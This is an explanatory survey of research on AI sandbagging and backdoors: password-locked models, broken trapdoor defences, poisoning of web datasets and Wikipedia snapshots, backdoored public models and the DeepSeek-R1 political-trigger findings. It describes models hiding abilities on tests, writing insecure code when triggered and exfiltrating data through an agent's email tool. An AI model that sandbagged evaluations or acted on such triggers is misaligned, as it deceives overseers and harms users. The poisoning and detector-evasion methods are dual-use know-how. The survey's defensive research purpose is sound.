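A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. If a model sandbagged on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it believing it was harmless. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) planted this problem to see which tests would uncover it. They planted it because researchers knew of only a few natural examples.

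They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not, so the password acted as a backdoor trigger for competent answers. They then tried to restore the ability without the password, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

For tasks with long answers, training on a single example of a good answer was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, even when they had different passwords.

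Training on poorer answers from a weaker model was less effective. The locked model outperformed the weaker one but often remained well below its own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real safety tests, including one in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good answer but a grader can recognise one. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and then trained on the best 64. This often worked, but it requires the locked model to succeed sometimes by chance. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, a round would have a 53% chance of containing no correct answer. Locked models that imitated a very weak mathematician did improve less. The method is therefore least reliable for abilities beyond those of human experts, which are among the ones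 developers most need to measure.

### Later work on drawing out hidden abilities

Since then, researchers have built locks that are meant to be harder to open. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 models of four kinds:

- models that follow an instruction to answer badly
- models with a password lock
- models that learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning
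- "circuit-broken" models, which have a password lock and further training that makes their internal activity very different when the password is missing

Another approach changes a model's internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares about 40 pairs of recordings of this activity, with the model answering honestly in one and sandbagging in the other, and uses the difference to restore the honest behaviour. This can work as well as fine-tuning, but the method is limited on circuit-broken models.

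For password-locked models, the honest recordings come from runs with the password, which a real investigator would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids needing the password by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. This partly restores the locked ability, and investigators can then look for components whose activity has changed.

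### Trapdoors for catching attackers

A defender can also plant a weakness as bait. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a defence against adversarial examples in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. The owner of an image classifier plants a backdoor, called a trapdoor, for each category. An attacker searching for a small change to an image that makes the classifier output a particular category should then find the trapdoor first, because it is the easiest way to get that output.

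The owner records the average internal activity that each trapdoor causes and uses this average as the trapdoor's signature. For each new image, a detector measures the angle between the internal activity the image causes and the signature for the category the classifier chose. If the angle is small, the detector flags the image.

The defence looked strong at first. With a trapdoor for every category, it detected at least 94% of adversarial examples from each of six standard attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%. This held for images of digits, road signs, small photographs and the faces of 1,283 people. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point. But the mathematical analysis did not prove that attacks would always lead to the trapdoors.

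In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) defeated the basic version of the honeypot defense in two and a half hours. The attack searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Each step changes the image to mislead the classifier if the classifier is still right, and to evade the detector otherwise. These two aims often conflict, so Carlini removed the part of each misleading step that would affect the detector. For example, if the best step for misleading the classifier were (3, 4) and only the first number affected the detector, the attack would use (0, 4).

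The detector then caught none of the adversarial examples at a false alarm rate of 10%. Its AUC was 0.02, so it nearly always rated them as less suspicious than clean images. The attacker did not need to know the signature, because ordinary adversarial examples fall into the trapdoor and averaging their internal activity gives a good estimate of it.

Shan and colleagues responded by planting several trapdoors per category and checking a random selection of neurons. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, then tested a version with random neurons. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with the 2% originally reported. It still succeeded 93% of the time when the detector was strict enough to reject half of all clean images. Trapdoors can therefore catch attackers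 who use standard tools, but not those who adapt to the defence.

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. It trains a model so that if an attacker gets past its safeguards, the model tends to give an answer that looks harmful but is useless in practice. In most tests, this training also reduced the number of successful attacks. However, it doesn't expose the attacker, and it involves no hidden trigger.

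### Are planted flaws too easy?

The main objection to all this work is that planted flaws may be easier to find or remove than flaws that arise on their own. Tao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. Their own searches found 315 natural backdoors in the clean models, while three scanners designed for planted backdoors found only 24, 53 and 65, all of them patches.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested a version of the objection. Most of their locks came from a short period of fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially, so they trained small models on a toy task with the lock present from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but the number was still small, and all of the models eventually unlocked.

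Natural sandbagging could differ in ways this test doesn't cover. A password lock is a simple rule, while a model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The locked models were also trained specifically on the strong behaviour, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which succeeded in unlocking models through training, similarly warns that models may be harder to unlock if they sandbag because of goals they have developed or through reasoning during a test.

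However, planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones. The natural patch in the ImageNet classifier covered 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger of the same type, so a search that favours small triggers might find the natural one first. Trapdoors, by contrast, depend on attacks finding the planted flaw before any natural one, and standard attacks usually did. Someone planting a flaw can also deliberately make it harder to uncover, as with circuit-broken locks, and cryptographic backdoors are probably harder to detect than any natural flaw.

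One reply to the objection is that an unrepresentative test can still rule out bad tools. If a method can't find a simple planted flaw, we have little reason to trust it to find a subtler natural one. Success is less informative, because the method may have detected only a side effect of the planting. This reply works only if the planted flaw is simpler than the natural one, so failure against a lock designed to resist the method may be weak evidence about how well it detects natural sandbagging.

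Researchers can also plant the same behaviour in several ways, as in the set of 48 sandbagging models. If a tool works only on models made in one way, it is probably detecting how they were made. The models that learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning may be the most useful for this test, because their training rewarded the behaviour without tying it to a password.

Testing on natural flaws avoids that problem, but nobody knows how many natural backdoors the 56 clean models contain. Tao and colleagues found 315, which shows that older scanners missed many, but not how many their own searches missed.

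## Reports from public models, datasets and deployed systems

Researchers have shown that an attacker could poison public datasets and publish backdoored models. They have also found that the DeepSeek-R1 model behaves suspiciously in ways that nobody has fully explained. But as of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a trigger-based backdoor in the weights of a deployed model.

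### Buying part of a training dataset

Most poisoning experiments start with poisoned examples already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would get them there. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, partly because of storage costs and copyright, so each developer has to download the pictures separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses.

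At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. To check whether developers were still downloading such datasets, researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The team then simulated an attack on its own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, replacing the same number got a chosen picture classified as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The attacker could not change the captions, so the team looked for images that already had suitable captions on $1,000 worth of domains. A realistic budget is therefore closer to $1,000 than $60. Neither attack used a trigger, though an attacker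 could presumably plant a backdoor the same way.

Developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia. The site took these snapshots twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. From past records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. Other languages were often more exposed, with a median of 8.2%. At the English rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to insert 250 documents, the number that made models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before that.

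Some of these weaknesses are now less serious. Six of the image datasets publish a hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check it. But three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards many harmless images. Of 2.9 million pictures from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the team recommended copying the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot while editors remove vandalism.

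Since then, Hu and colleagues have shown that poisoned pretraining text can make an agent run an attacker's command. However, they added the poison directly to their own dataset, and for their main result they used 0.1% poison, ten times the share that $60 would have bought in LAION-400M. Neither study tested the whole route from a purchased domain or Wikipedia edit, through a developer's filters, to a working backdoor.

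### Demonstrations with public models

An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't have to evade the original developer's checks. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, as they describe in *PoisonGPT*. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise answered normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

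On the ToxiGen benchmark, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that testing would miss the change, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and was unlikely to reveal a false fact about the moon. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose that the model had been altered. The demonstration therefore shows that someone could publish such a model, but not how many people a page without that warning would fool. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest, since their company was developing a tool to certify where models come from.

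*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, from February 2025, describes a coding model that adds a malicious script to the web pages it writes. Planting the backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear reported doing something similar with ten examples, in about an hour and for less than $100. Paxton-Fear is a university lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account and links to Paxton-Fear's posts on X. Paxton-Fear first trained an open-weight model to write code in a different style, and the model kept using that style even when told to stop. The next version regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Paxton-Fear also found larger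 models easier to alter than smaller ones.

Antipov mentions no trigger, and the flaw appeared in response to new requests and on unfamiliar subjects, although news reports called this a backdoor. A model that always writes insecure code is easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered. Ten examples were enough, fewer than most of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier needed, perhaps because Paxton-Fear controlled all the training data and there were no clean examples to counteract the insecure ones.

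AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a clearer case. The researcher used LoRA adapters to backdoor five open-weight models, which took between 14 minutes and a few hours for each model. The trigger was a request to modify a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All the triggered outputs contained the malicious payload, and the models behaved normally on every other task tested. Like the company-specific file path that Hu and colleagues used, this trigger would occur naturally in the work of the attacker's targets.

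Some companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers to keep their data away from foreign servers. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, argues that this addresses only the network threat, although the model itself may be controlling an agent's tools. Antipov reports that Kaplan built a model that, while working on drug development, stole data by sending it out through the agent's email tool. Running a model locally would not prevent this unless the company also restricted the tool.

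On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team also warned about poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents. Minnich and colleagues focus on post-training. Experiments by Boisvert and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues suggest that attacks through either datasets or checkpoints can work at that stage.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The security company CrowdStrike found a possible trigger, which it had not planted, in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given ordinary instructions, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement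 banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

CrowdStrike tested 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the instructions, five times each. Another language model judged the code, and its verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's for 91% of the 85 responses checked.

The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, though it is often reported as "up to 50%". Each version of the instructions produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 responses, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison. Even if the words had no effect, 120 comparisons would produce three or four such differences on average. The Tibet prompt also mentioned an industrial control system, which may have affected the code.

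The overall pattern is more convincing than that one figure. CrowdStrike found significant effects for several related words that it had reason to suspect in advance. A smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's responses, showed largely the same pattern, often more strongly.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused. Sometimes its private reasoning contained a plan for a full answer, but it still refused. The researchers ran the model without an outside filter, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

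### Innocent and hostile explanations

Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to comply, and that the model learned negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after training models to write insecure code. The comparison is only suggestive, because here political training would have to cause the insecure code.

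CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Somebody could still have deliberately trained it to write weaker code for groups the Chinese government opposes. The affected groups are consistent with that explanation, and a modest increase in common mistakes would be easy to deny. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* accuses DeepSeek of "weaponizing" its compliance with regulations, which implies an intent that CrowdStrike did not find.

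The small size of the effect is also evidence against a deliberate backdoor. By the measures used for planted backdoors, the attack success rate would be 27.2% and the leakage 19%, whereas experimenters often achieve success rates above 90% with almost no leakage. One of the flawed programs was not valid code, so it would have alerted the user instead of exposing them without their knowledge.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

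| Evidence | Expected from a side effect | Expected from a deliberate backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Political material, with no flawed code aimed at these groups | Flawed code paired with the sensitive words |
| Quality of the code | More mistakes of every kind | Working code with exploitable flaws |
| Other groups the model views negatively | Similar effect | Little or no effect |
| A clean model trained only on the political material | Similar effect | No effect |

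The training data would be the strongest evidence, but DeepSeek would have to release it. Outsiders could run the other three tests. CrowdStrike already has some data for the third, because its list of possible triggers included the Islamic State.

### Known attacks through model hubs

Most known attacks through model hubs use ordinary malicious code. AI-Radar's *Critical Alert* describes a typical case, a supposed privacy filter on Hugging Face that was used to spread malware. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in about 400 of the more than a million models on the site.

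Attackers have good reason to prefer malicious code, because it can run as soon as somebody loads the file. A backdoor does nothing until it is triggered, and can then do damage only if the model has enough permissions. The figures may also be skewed towards malicious code because scanners recognise it much more reliably than altered weights.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Ordinary users of a model with a well-made backdoor see nothing to report. Even when the payload appears, it may look like a normal mistake. A programmer who finds a security flaw in generated code, for example, will probably blame the model's general unreliability. Hugging Face disabled the PoisonGPT repository because its creators had publicly admitted what they had done, which a real attacker would not do.

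Suppose 50 models in use had backdoors, and each had a 1% chance of leading to a public, confirmed report. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each had a 10% chance of leading to a report, the chance of hearing about none would be about 0.5%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against a large number of easily discovered backdoors, but not against a few carefully hidden ones.

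Altered weights are also common for other reasons. Harabor, Ye and colleagues note in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing one of these models with the original would always reveal changes, so an attacker could hide a backdoor among those changes. Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction found without knowing the trigger worked no better than a random one.

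Carlini and colleagues searched for attacks directly, which gives better evidence than a lack of reports. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single match, a domain that a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images, and their last download was in August 2022.

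### Provenance and scanning

Current advice treats malicious code and altered weights as separate problems. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as the first defence against code hidden in model files, and scans high-visibility models in its catalogue, Foundry. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, covers models, datasets and adapters in its guidance on AI supply chains. *Supply Chain*, idvorkin-ai-tools' summary of that guidance, warns that a backdoored model can pass published benchmarks, a malicious adapter can compromise a trusted model, and attackers may take over a supplier's account or imitate its name.

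Security specialists disagree about what would replace inspection. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* points out, as Liu and colleagues did, that a model is much harder to inspect than an ordinary program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the real issue is whether anyone has tampered with the model. It recommends verifiable records of the model's origins, training that others can repeat, and files that reveal any later change. Repeating the training may be the hardest of these. Huynh and Hardouin argue that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much.

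Each check covers only part of the supply chain:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Malicious code in the model file | Any backdoor in the weights |
| Publisher's exact name | Lookalike accounts such as "EleuterAI" | A stolen account or a dishonest publisher |
| Comparison with the official weights | Changes made after release | A backdoor already in the official version |
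| Hashes of training data | Pictures that changed after collection | Poison present when the maintainer collected the data |
| Verified training records | A model that did not come from the stated data and method | Poison in the stated data |

For adapters, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) proposes a two-stage check before a company puts them into use.

Because a backdoor may pass all these checks, the Microsoft researcher behind Lazarus also recommends monitoring agents and restricting what they can run, TechRadar reports. For example, a coding agent that cannot reach unknown websites cannot download an attacker's program, even if a trigger makes it try. But this would not stop a model from writing insecure code that a person later runs, so the code still needs a security review.
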